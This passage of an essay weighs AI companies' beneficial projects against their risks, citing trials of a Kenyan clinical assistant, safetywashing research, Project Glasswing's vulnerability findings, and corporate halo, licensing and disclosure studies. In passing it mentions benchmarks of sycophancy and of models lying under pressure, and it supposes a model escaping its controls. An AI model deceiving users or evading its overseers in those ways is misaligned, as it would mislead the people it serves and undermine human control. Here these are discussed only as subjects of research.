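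*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the AI tool and others did not. All but one of the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But they judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the records more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

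*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The researchers assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures over 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the group without it.

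Those raw percentages are slightly misleading because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group but only 401 to the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool might have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a dramatic benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

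The trial confirmed that records improved. Expert reviewers judged 92% of a sample of red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the alerts, and the reviewers thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow an alert were unjustified. How clinicians used the tool may therefore partly explain the missing benefit.

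The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Several Penda staff worked on both studies, and two of them held stock options in Penda. The trial was still considerably more independent than the first study, and its result was less impressive.

OpenAI's share of the benefit is hard to estimate. Penda chose OpenAI's product before receiving the offer of support, and designed AI Consult so that another developer's model could replace GPT-4o. Years earlier, a simpler system of programmed reminders, together with other efforts to improve quality, had raised Penda's adherence to clinical guidelines from about 40% to over 90%. Penda might well have built something similar with another supplier.

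The trial checked for one hazard from OpenAI's system, bad medical advice that harms a patient. It found no serious harm linked to the tool, but it was too small to detect rare harms.

Unlike AlphaFold, medical assistants depend on general capability. When OpenAI announced the Penda partnership, it reported that scores on its HealthBench test had doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3. Making a model better at medicine by making it more capable overall can also make it better at harmful tasks.

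### What an AI tutor adds

The same questions apply in education. Suppose a company gives its AI tutor to pupils who use an online exercise service, and their maths scores rise by 6 points over a term. A similar group uses the exercises without the tutor and gains 5 points, so the tutor added only one point. If the company reported the 6-point gain and left out the second group, the figure would be accurate but would make the tutor's effect look six times as large as it was.

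None of the studies of AlphaFold, GNoME or AI Consult measured the risk from frontier models, or was designed to. They can show whether a project deserves praise as science or medicine, but their results, good or bad, don't change how dangerous the company's models are.

### Safety research and general capability

Safety research should lower a company's own risk more than beneficial-use projects do, because it deals with the company's own systems. But more capable models often score higher on safety tests, so a company could train a larger model, publish the higher scores as progress in safety, and release something more dangerous than its predecessor.

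To find out how often this could happen, Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing*, the 2024 benchmark study, first worked out a general capability score for each of 26 chat models. The researchers collected results from 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its results had the same average and spread, then used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the single weighted mixture of tests on which the models differed most. This mixture accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. A model's capability score is its total on the mixture:

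capability score = sum over the tests of (weight of the test × the model's rescaled result)

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. If two rankings of five models differed only in the order of the last two, the correlation would be 0.9. Capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety test that correlates that strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test.

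In the table below, a higher test score always means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answering hard questions, used in research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 0.78 |
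| Avoiding social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | Three jailbreak tests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability. Ren and colleagues give an example of the confusion this causes. Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety metric, although that part correlated 0.77 with capability and the test's designers had included it only as a contrast to the part that measures bias. The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the same growth in capability that raises a model's scores on ethics and truthfulness also gives it more knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

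A safety property can still be valuable when scores on it correlate highly with general capability. A hospital is better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a bigger computer. But if the score would have risen anyway, the safety team can't take credit for the rise. A technique that raises the score of one fixed model can still deserve credit, because capability was held constant. Ren and colleagues accept this but think researchers too often abandon such controls once a test becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good.

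The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed the pattern. They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety test report its correlation with capability, and that developers recheck old tests as methods change. Several of them later tried to build a better test of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether a model's beliefs are accurate separately from whether it states them truthfully under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which supports the earlier suspicion that tests of "truthfulness" had mostly measured knowledge.

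Safety research can also reduce one danger and increase another by making a company more willing to deploy its models. If a monitoring tool cuts accidents per deployment by a quarter, and the company responds by doubling the number of deployments, total accidents rise by half even though the tool works as advertised. To judge the tool's effect on the company's risk, an outsider needs to know how the company changed its deployments in response.

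### Project Glasswing

Programmes that give defenders early access to a model with hacking skills address a hazard that the company partly created. Claude Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, one such programme, include Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic* recounts. Attackers can't use a flaw that the partners have fixed, whether they have a stolen copy of Mythos or another company's model.

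Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, according to Techzine. Anthropic said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws.

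Project Glasswing has drawn its strongest criticism on this question. Schneier, a security researcher and long-standing commentator, welcomed the discoveries in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) but pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He called the project "a fantastic PR move", objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reproduce the results, and that Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations before anyone had verified the findings, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

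Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some details, since a public list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to flaws that have been fixed, or to totals of how many flaws maintainers have confirmed and patched.

Those totals matter much more than the number found. If maintainers could fix 300 serious flaws a month, 10,000 would take them nearly three years. If attackers got an equally skilled model after one year, only 3,600 would be fixed by then. The programme's contribution would be less than that, because defenders would have found some of the 3,600 without Mythos. These rates are invented, but any real estimate would have to include the same quantities.

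flyingpenguin also argues that cheap public models can reproduce the showcase results. If so, keeping Mythos from general release protects people less than Anthropic's publicity suggests, because attackers already have the means. The patching would be all the more urgent, however. The criticism weakens Anthropic's claim to be guarding something exceptional and strengthens the case for the work its partners are doing.

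How much credit Anthropic deserves for lowering its own risk depends on what Glasswing is compared with. Glasswing very probably reduced that risk compared with releasing Mythos to everybody at once. If the alternative was never building Mythos, the credit depends on how soon another company would have built something similar and whether it would have warned defenders first. The programme also introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers, so it may have helped Anthropic's sales and, through them, paid for more capable models.

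### Green patents and polluting plants

Research on pollution shows that a firm's reputation can poorly reflect both the good and the harm it does. In *The ESG-Innovation Disconnect*, Cohen, Gurun and Nguyen (2020) studied American patents for environmental technology and found that oil, gas and other energy producers were among the key innovators, with more and better green patents than most firms. Yet these producers tend to get low environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, and many sustainable investment funds exclude them.

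An oil company's patents could help the climate a good deal, and it would be a mistake to dismiss them because of who owns them. But they don't clean up the company's own wells and refineries unless it uses the inventions there. Similarly, DeepMind's work on proteins can be valuable without lowering the company's own risk.

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied American firms that sold polluting plants. The buyers tended to face weaker environmental pressure and often had supply-chain or joint-venture links with the sellers. Pollution did not fall after the sales, but the sellers promoted their environmental policies to investors, received better ESG ratings and paid less to comply with regulations.

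This kind of sale would pass a careless version of the test for risk reduction, because the seller no longer owns the hazard. An AI company could do something similar by licensing a risky model to a partner, or by leaving a dangerous service to a firm it partly owns. Its own products would look safer, but the public would face the same danger. Outsiders should therefore keep tracking a model after it changes hands, and keep counting its risk against the company that built it.

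### When benefits might justify some risk

Defenders of these projects can reply that faster progress in biology and better schooling are worth having in their own right, even if they don't lower the company's risk. People accept some danger from cars, surgery and electricity in exchange for their benefits, and a company that did enormous good might reasonably be allowed to run some risk too. Refusing all risk would also harm people, including patients who would go without treatments that AI could have helped to find.

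This argument is serious, and the benefits should not be belittled, but a benefit can justify a risk only if avoiding the risk would mean losing the benefit. Biologists could have had all of AlphaFold's predictions even if Google had never released a chatbot, so those predictions don't justify a chatbot's dangers. Penda's assistant does need a general-purpose model, so its benefits can be weighed against the dangers of GPT-4o. Those benefits do little to justify a far more powerful successor unless it would help patients more, which would take another trial to establish.

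The people who benefit from AI may also be different from the people it puts at risk. A patient in Nairobi can agree to see a clinician who uses AI, but a bank's customers haven't agreed to the risk of an AI-assisted robbery. Governments handle similar conflicts over dams and chemical plants by estimating benefits and risks separately and then deciding what to allow. AI companies' showcases provide material, often good, for estimating the benefits, but a government would need evidence about the models themselves to estimate the risks.

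## How good works soften judgement outside a company and restraint inside it

Officials who want to estimate benefits and risks separately have to resist what psychologists call the halo effect, the common tendency to let a good impression of one thing influence judgement of something unrelated. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that when army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence and character, each man's ratings were too similar to be accurate. An officer who liked one thing about a soldier apparently rated everything else higher too.

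Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, used a similar idea to theorise that the goodwill a company earns through giving acts like insurance if it later does harm. When that happens, people ask whether the company was careless or merely unlucky. Those who already think well of it are more likely to settle on bad luck, so they punish it less.

Like other insurance, goodwill could make a company less careful. Suppose an accident would cost a company $1 billion in fines and lost business, and an $8 million precaution would cut the chance of one from 3% to 2%. The precaution saves $10 million on average, so it is worth buying. If goodwill would reduce the loss to $600 million, the precaution saves only $6 million, and a company that considered only its own costs would skip it. The good works would have kept the risk at 3% instead of 2%, even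 if they were all sincere and useful.

### BP's advertising and the 2010 oil spill

The oil company BP gave economists an unusually good chance to test the insurance theory. From 2000 to 2008 it ran its Beyond Petroleum campaign, with a new sun logo and advertisements about its care for the environment. By 2008 a third of respondents in one survey considered BP a green brand. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, spilling about 206 million gallons of oil.

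In *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (2014), Barrage, Chyn and Hastings compared BP's American petrol stations with other brands' stations before, during and after the spill. They had prices for 5,526 stations, but their sales data covered only purchases on a fuel card that businesses and public bodies give to their drivers. They chose comparison stations in postcodes without a BP station, because price cuts at a BP station might have lowered its neighbours' prices too.

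In May 2010, BP's prices, net of wholesale costs, fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the comparison stations, or up to 18% of a typical retail margin. Over the five months before BP sealed the well, the fall averaged 1.1 cents, and card sales were 4.2% lower. Drivers punished the company, but its prices recovered by the end of the year.

Some cities had seen much more of the campaign than others, but BP may have advertised most where people already liked it. Barrage and colleagues therefore used differences in how many elections cities held during the campaign. Political advertisements crowd out commercial ones, so cities with more elections saw fewer BP advertisements for reasons unrelated to residents' opinion of the company. On this comparison, an extra $3.6 million of earlier advertising in a city (one standard deviation) reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents a gallon, more than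 enough to cancel the average fall.

The advertising made no detectable difference to card sales, perhaps because drivers of company vehicles are not typical customers, but it may have helped BP keep its stations. BP's share of stations fell by about 6% after the spill in areas with little earlier advertising, and showed no clear fall in areas with heavy advertising. Barrage and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because they could not account for everything BP and its rivals did to win over station owners.

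BP's environmental message itself seems to have mattered. Its corporate advertising protected prices more in postcodes with many hybrid cars, green buildings and Green Party donors, while advertisements for local stations and their shops showed no such pattern. Brand familiarity alone would not obviously have a larger effect on people who care about the environment.

Barrage and colleagues suggest that the campaign led drivers to blame the spill on bad luck. They didn't ask any drivers, so this is an inference. Elections presumably also crowded out other oil companies' advertising, which could account for some of the effect. If drivers did blame bad luck, they were too generous, because a national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors. The commission also noted that many of the decisions that increased the risk had saved the companies time and money.

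Heflin and Wallace (2017), in *The BP Oil Spill*, found that among companies drilling in US waters, those that had disclosed more environmental information lost less of their share value after the spill. This might not be reputational cover. If the companies that disclosed more were better prepared for accidents or new rules, investors had good reason to mark their shares down less.

### Fines for foreign bribery

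Consumers may favour a responsible company because they expect its products to be better or see buying from it as a way of giving to charity. Neither reason should affect a prosecutor, so any leniency from prosecutors would point to a halo effect. Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied prosecutors enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials. Socially responsible companies paid about $2 million less in fines than others, although their bribes were no different and they had cooperated no more.

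A later version of the work, *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019), covers 131 cases against listed American companies between 1989 and 2016, nearly all of which ended in a negotiated settlement. The researchers measured responsibility with a commercial rating based on roughly 60 indicators, such as charitable giving and treatment of employees, and compared each company with others in its industry. They also accounted for the revenue from the bribes, which is the starting point for setting fines under the official guidelines. A company whose rating was one standard deviation higher paid about 30% less, or $6.6 million off an average penalty of $22 million.

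Better-rated companies might have committed milder offences in ways the case files don't record. Hong and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the length of the legal code in each company's home state, adjusted for population. Companies in states with longer codes relative to population tend to have higher ratings, but state law has little influence on whether a subsidiary abroad pays bribes. This method raised the estimated discount to 65%, or $14.3 million.

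The 65% figure overstates the discount even if the method is sound. The analysis used the logarithm of the fine, so a coefficient of −0.65 means that the fine is multiplied by e^−0.65, or about 0.52, which is a discount of 48%. The same correction turns the simpler estimate of 30% into 26%, and a second version of the state-law estimate comes to 36%.

A discount of a quarter to a half would be large, but its size is open to doubt. Hong and colleagues had to estimate the revenue from the bribes in 48 of the 131 cases. States with long legal codes also differ in earnings, in judges' pay and in the share that are in the South, although adjusting for these differences did not shrink the estimate. Better-rated companies were no more likely to have reported themselves, so greater honesty about the offence does not seem to explain the discount.

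The researchers offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them. Prosecutors may give a well-regarded company the benefit of the doubt, or they may settle for less because they expect a jury to give it the benefit of the doubt. Either way, the company pays less for a similar offence because of unrelated conduct. Officials deciding whether to investigate an AI company have similar discretion, though nobody seems to have measured whether showcases affect how they use it.

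### Why false claims may seldom succeed

Pope and Wæraas (2015) argue in *CSR-Washing is Rare* that companies seldom get away with manufacturing goodwill, despite its value. They define CSR-washing as the successful use of a false claim about corporate social responsibility (CSR) to improve a company's competitive position. They set out five conditions that must all hold for it to occur, and review the research on each.

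| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Consumers want responsible conduct and will pay for it | Nearly all say they want it, but in one survey 72% would not pay more than 10% extra |
| Companies advertise their good works and consumers notice | Much of the publicity is local or internal; in one survey 11% of consumers remembered hearing any in the past year |
| Companies do not do what they advertise | This is common, but much more so in schemes with vague rules and no audits |
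| Consumers do not check | Ratings and watchdog groups are plentiful, but only 13% of consumers in one survey had read a company's responsibility report online in the past year |
| Consumers believe the claim without proof | Surveys show deep distrust, yet towels with fake ethical labels outsold similar unlabelled ones in a New York department store |

Because a false claim can fail at any of these points, Pope and Wæraas conclude that successful washing is fragile and probably much rarer than the public and activists believe. If each of the five conditions held half the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only about 3% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because a company with a large advertising budget can choose a popular cause, make sure people hear about it and pick a claim that is hard to check.

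The surveys are the best argument against assuming that showcases fool people. They show a public that is inattentive and suspicious, rather than gullible as critics often assume, and people who have never heard of the Nairobi clinics can't be misled by them.

However, the argument is about false claims, and the claims in most AI showcases are true, as they were for Chevron's butterfly preserve. A sceptic who checks such a claim will find that it is true, and may end up more impressed with the company.

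Pope and Wæraas also looked mainly at shoppers. Prosecutors, health ministers and job-seeking engineers can favour a responsible company without paying extra for its product, and those who deal with AI companies have probably heard of their projects. The bribery cases suggest that a halo could matter even if most of the public ignores a company's good works.

### When a good reputation makes a scandal worse

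Building goodwill can also hurt a company. In experiments for *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Wagner, Lutz and Weitz found that people thought a company more hypocritical when it proclaimed its high standards before they learned of its bad conduct than when it did so afterwards. These results suggest that getting good news out early, as insurance theory implies a company should, carries a risk.

The two findings may be compatible if the effect depends on what the company has a good reputation for. In *Reputation and Corporate Social Responsibility Aberrations, Trends, and Hypocrisy*, Janney and Gove (2011) studied companies involved in a scandal over backdated stock options, which had let executives buy shares at favourable past prices. A general reputation for responsibility softened the stock market's reaction, but a reputation for good corporate governance made it harsher, apparently because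 such a company had led people to expect that it wouldn't backdate options.

For an AI company, this would mean that a showcase unrelated to its own risks, such as a medical project, offers better protection after a safety failure than a safety project does. A company that had advertised its careful model testing would look hypocritical if a model escaped its controls, while a company known for curing diseases might get some sympathy. Nobody has tested this on AI companies.

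*AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) describes an experiment on how people react when a company turns out to have lied about whether it used AI. 401 Americans imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company, which then covered less of their costs than they had hoped. The company had claimed either to use AI or not to use it. Participants rated the company from 1 to 7 after learning whether it had used AI to calculate their coverage.

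| | It used AI | It did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **It had said it used AI** | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| **It had said it did not use AI** | 2.12 | 3.39 |

The insurer that falsely denied using AI scored much lower (2.12) than the one that truthfully denied it (3.39). Participants also felt more betrayed by it and were less willing to renew their policies. An insurer that falsely boasted of using AI scored about the same as one that used it and said so. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla infer that exposed boasting does a company no harm, perhaps because people have come to expect it.

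That depends on the comparison. Neither the boaster nor the honest insurer in the right-hand column used AI, yet the boaster scored almost a full point lower. Participants seem to have disliked any insurer connected with AI, whether it used AI or only claimed to. The boaster's rating may already have been too low for the lie to reduce it further.

The insurer also used AI rather than developing it, and its lies had nothing to do with good works or danger, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people would judge OpenAI or Anthropic if a showcase proved misleading. It gives some reason to think that hiding an unwelcome fact angers people more than exaggerating does. If that holds for AI developers, a company caught concealing a dangerous test result would suffer more than one caught overselling a clinic.

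### Whether good news about AI calms people

Several experiments have tested whether stories about AI's benefits change what people think of its risks. In one from May 2024, Americans who read a mock news article on what AI could do for health, jobs and education became more hopeful about its effects on daily life, by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. They also became somewhat more likely to think its benefits outweigh its risks, but their support for federal regulation did not fall. A matching article about AI's dangers lowered hopes by twice as much and increased support for regulation.

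Brodeur, Cook and Valenta got a similar result with 2,142 Americans and a narrower subject in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). Some participants read that AI can save energy in buildings, others read that AI uses enormous amounts of electricity, and a control group read neither. The answers below are on scales from −100 to 100.

| Change relative to the control group | Good news | Bad news |
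|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (could easily be chance) | −10.5 |
| Support for more environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant at the usual 5% level) | +5.4 |

The good news strongly affected opinions on its own subject but had little effect on opinions of AI's impact on humanity. The paper's abstract states that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the combined result falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. The effect was clearer when participants read the message as a news report, with support falling by 6 points. The bad news may have affected a wider range of opinions partly because it described AI in general, while the good news described particular uses in buildings.

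In the one clear halo effect, people who had read about energy savings in buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, by 8 points, although the chatbot would not reduce their heating use. Brodeur and colleagues think consumers may group very different technologies together as "AI". AlphaFold could plausibly help sell Gemini in the same way, even if it did not reduce fears about Gemini.

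A showcase might weaken support for regulation by making people trust the company more, or by making them think AI is less dangerous. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust and perceived risk as separate influences on support for AI regulation. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who saw AI as a high risk favoured regulation more, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. If these links are causal, a showcase that increased trust in a company would not lead to lighter rules unless it also made people think AI was less dangerous.

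People who expect AI to do good often still want more regulation. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports that 65% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure was 83% among those who expected AI to have very negative effects and 43% among those who expected very positive ones. So even if a campaign turned every pessimist into an enthusiast, a large minority might still want more regulation.

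Good news about AI doesn't necessarily reduce worry, either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about AI ending humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People can evidently have several concerns about AI at once, so they might also be able to admire its medical uses while fearing its military ones.

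None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, showed people a real AI company's showcase and then asked how dangerous they thought its systems were. The closest evidence suggests that one article about AI's benefits has a small effect on the general public's view of AI's risks and little or none on support for regulation. Years of publicity might do more, as BP's did. Officials and investors might respond differently from people who take online surveys.

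### Good deeds as a licence

Managers and staff hear about their company's good works more often than anyone else. Some psychologists think this could make them less careful because of moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done good to allow themselves worse conduct afterwards.

Company records show that good and bad conduct often go together, but this does not prove licensing. Kotchen and Moon (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, followed nearly 3,000 listed companies over 15 years and found that those that did more harm went on to do more good. The pattern was stronger in industries under close public scrutiny. Companies with governance problems tended to respond with good works in other areas instead of reforming their governance.

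In these cases the harm came first, so the good works look like an attempt to repair a reputation. An AI company that opened a medical programme after a security failure would fit the same pattern. The programme might be excellent, but its timing would be a reason to ask whether the company had also fixed its security.

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for the opposite order, with good conduct coming before bad. Among 49 Fortune 500 companies, those with a better record of social responsibility later behaved worse toward the people their business affected. The link was stronger where the chief executive made a point of appearing moral in public. Licensing would predict this, but the sample is small and other explanations are possible. For example, an ambitious chief executive might both launch more good works and take more risks, without either causing the other.

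An experiment can deal with that problem by assigning the good works at random. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired online workers for a short job and told some of them that the employer was also giving to charity. Roughly a fifth more workers shirked when they heard about the giving. Further versions pointed to licensing as the reason, as the workers seem to have felt that they had already taken part in something good.

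The workers in the experiment were temporary, and they cheated a distant employer out of a little money. An engineer who ignores a warning about a dangerous model has much more at stake and has colleagues who may notice. The experiment shows that an employer's good works can make staff behave worse, but it can't show how often this happens in a laboratory whose staff care about their work.

The wider evidence for licensing has weakened under scrutiny. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, there is about a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person who had just done good would behave worse than one who had not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Published studies had found larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that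 researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Blanken and colleagues had also tried three times to reproduce a well-known licensing result and failed.

In *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) then applied two statistical corrections for missing studies. One left an effect of 0.18, a little over half the original estimate, and the other left practically nothing. Such corrections are unreliable, so the true average effect could be small or zero.

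Rotella and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined more than a hundred experiments and found a much larger licensing effect when somebody had watched the participant do good, and little effect when nobody had. People may be relying on the reputation they have just earned more than easing their own consciences. Showcases are public, so licensing may be more likely after them. Even so, it would be rash to blame any particular lapse at an AI company on licensing.

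### Staff who police the mission

A company's good works could also make it more careful, by attracting people who will object when it falls short. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry business and advertised jobs with and without a mention of its social purpose. Mentioning it brought in about 25% more applicants, and the people it attracted worked faster and more accurately. List also co-wrote the study in which charity made workers shirk, so a mission can plausibly draw in better workers and still tempt some of them to cut corners.

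Staff objections at Anthropic and OpenAI became very public in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

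OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. This is weak evidence, because a company could easily say it even if it weren't true. The reply would have been more informative if OpenAI had named a launch it had delayed and the fault that caused the delay. Robinson's criticism deserves more weight, because Robinson had worked on the safety reports and gave up a job to make it. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and two resignations can't establish how a large company usually behaves.

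Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, gave a personal estimate that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. As his estimate shows, outsiders can't assume that people who care about safety work only for companies they think are safe. Some may join or stay because the danger seems great and the work therefore important. A large and sincere safety team is evidence that a company's staff take the risk seriously, but only weak evidence that the risk is low.

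In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to quit. The case for leaving is that these employees give a company their skill and reputation, which it may use to build more dangerous systems. If enough of them left, the company would find it harder to recruit and to reassure outsiders.

The argument for staying at a company is that somebody has to be there to object. Suppose a company picks five staff at random to review each launch, and 40% of its staff would speak up about a particular danger. The chance that at least one reviewer speaks up is 92%. If half of the staff who would speak up resigned and the company replaced them with people who would keep quiet, the chance would fall to 67%.

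Those figures matter only if an objection can stop or change a launch. Each resignation removes some protection if managers listen to objections. But if managers launch regardless, the people who stay prevent little, and their presence may reassure regulators and recruits who can't see that objections are being ignored.

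## What companies publish and what they leave out

Outsiders usually learn whether an AI company's managers listen to objections only if the company tells them. The company has more reason to mention a launch it delayed after a warning than one it went ahead with despite a warning. Selective disclosure means publishing favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones, so that true statements leave a false impression.

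A well-known result in economics suggests that leaving out unfavorable information shouldn't work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that a sensible audience will treat silence as bad news. The argument assumes that companies can prove what they disclose, that disclosure costs them nothing, and that everybody knows they have the information. Under those assumptions, all but the worst companies have a reason to disclose.

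### How secrecy unravels

Suppose outside experts have scored the safety controls of five AI companies at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Each company has a certificate showing its score, which it can publish or keep private but can't forge. Outsiders know the five scores but not which company got which.

Suppose five companies score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and each can publish its score or stay silent. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that every company scores the average, 50. The companies with 70 and 90 publish because their scores are higher than that. The three silent companies now average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the company with 30 also publishes. Outsiders then know that the last company scored 10, and it gains nothing by staying silent.

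Economists call this process unravelling. The company that scored 30 has poor controls and would rather say nothing, but it publishes so that nobody mistakes it for the worst. If real audiences assumed that silent companies had the worst controls, regulators would hardly need to demand information from AI companies.

### When silence gets too much credit

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

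Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a sender revealed nothing, so senders benefited from withholding low numbers. Senders seem to have understood this, since their predictions of receivers' behavior were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

The receivers kept making this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses, and people who judge AI companies seldom get such feedback either. But the receivers were strangers guessing numbers for small sums, and a regulator with expert staff ought to be more suspicious.

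Unravelling can stop even if part of the audience reasons correctly. Suppose 60% of the people judging the five companies ignore silence and assume a score of 50, while the rest correctly work out that the silent companies average 20. A silent company then gets an average rating of 38 (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20), so the companies that scored 10 and 30 are both better off saying nothing.

Silence is also harder to interpret when outsiders don't know whether a company has the information. Imagine 100 companies, half of whose models would fail a test for dangerous knowledge. Sixty companies have run the test, and the 30 that passed publish their results. Of the 70 silent companies, 30 failed the test and 40 never ran it. Twenty of those 40 would have passed, so an outsider should think that a silent company has a 29% chance (20 in 70) of having a model that would pass. Companies that know their models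 failed benefit from this estimate, because outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that never ran the test.

If 90 of the 100 companies had run the test, only 5 of the 55 silent ones (9%) would have a model that could pass. Outsiders can therefore learn something from a list of the tests a company has run, even without the results, because a missing result looks much worse when they know the company ran the test.

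### Why harsher penalties can make some companies say less

Critics can punish a company that they catch disclosing information selectively. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents an economic model of how companies respond to that threat. The paper uses the word "greenwash" only for selective disclosure, in which what a company says is true but incomplete.

One example is an American government programme in which electricity companies voluntarily reported cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Participants could report on individual projects instead of the whole company. Between 1995 and 2003 they reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. Companies that stayed out of the programme cut their emissions over the same period.

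In the model, a company has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. Managers may or may not know each result when they report to investors. They can withhold results but not invent them. If they report one success and say nothing about the other activity, activists may investigate. If the activists prove that the managers knew the other activity had failed, they penalise the company, for example with a boycott. They do not penalise a company for the failure itself, or for reporting nothing at all.

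The managers face a difficult choice only when they know of one success and one failure. They can report both, report only the success (greenwash), or stay silent. Their best choice depends on the expected penalty (the chance that activists catch them multiplied by the size of the penalty) and on how likely investors thought a success was beforehand.

To see how this works, suppose a success adds $100 million to the company's value and a failure adds nothing, and managers have a 50% chance of having learned each result. The model then gives these choices for managers who know of one success and one failure:

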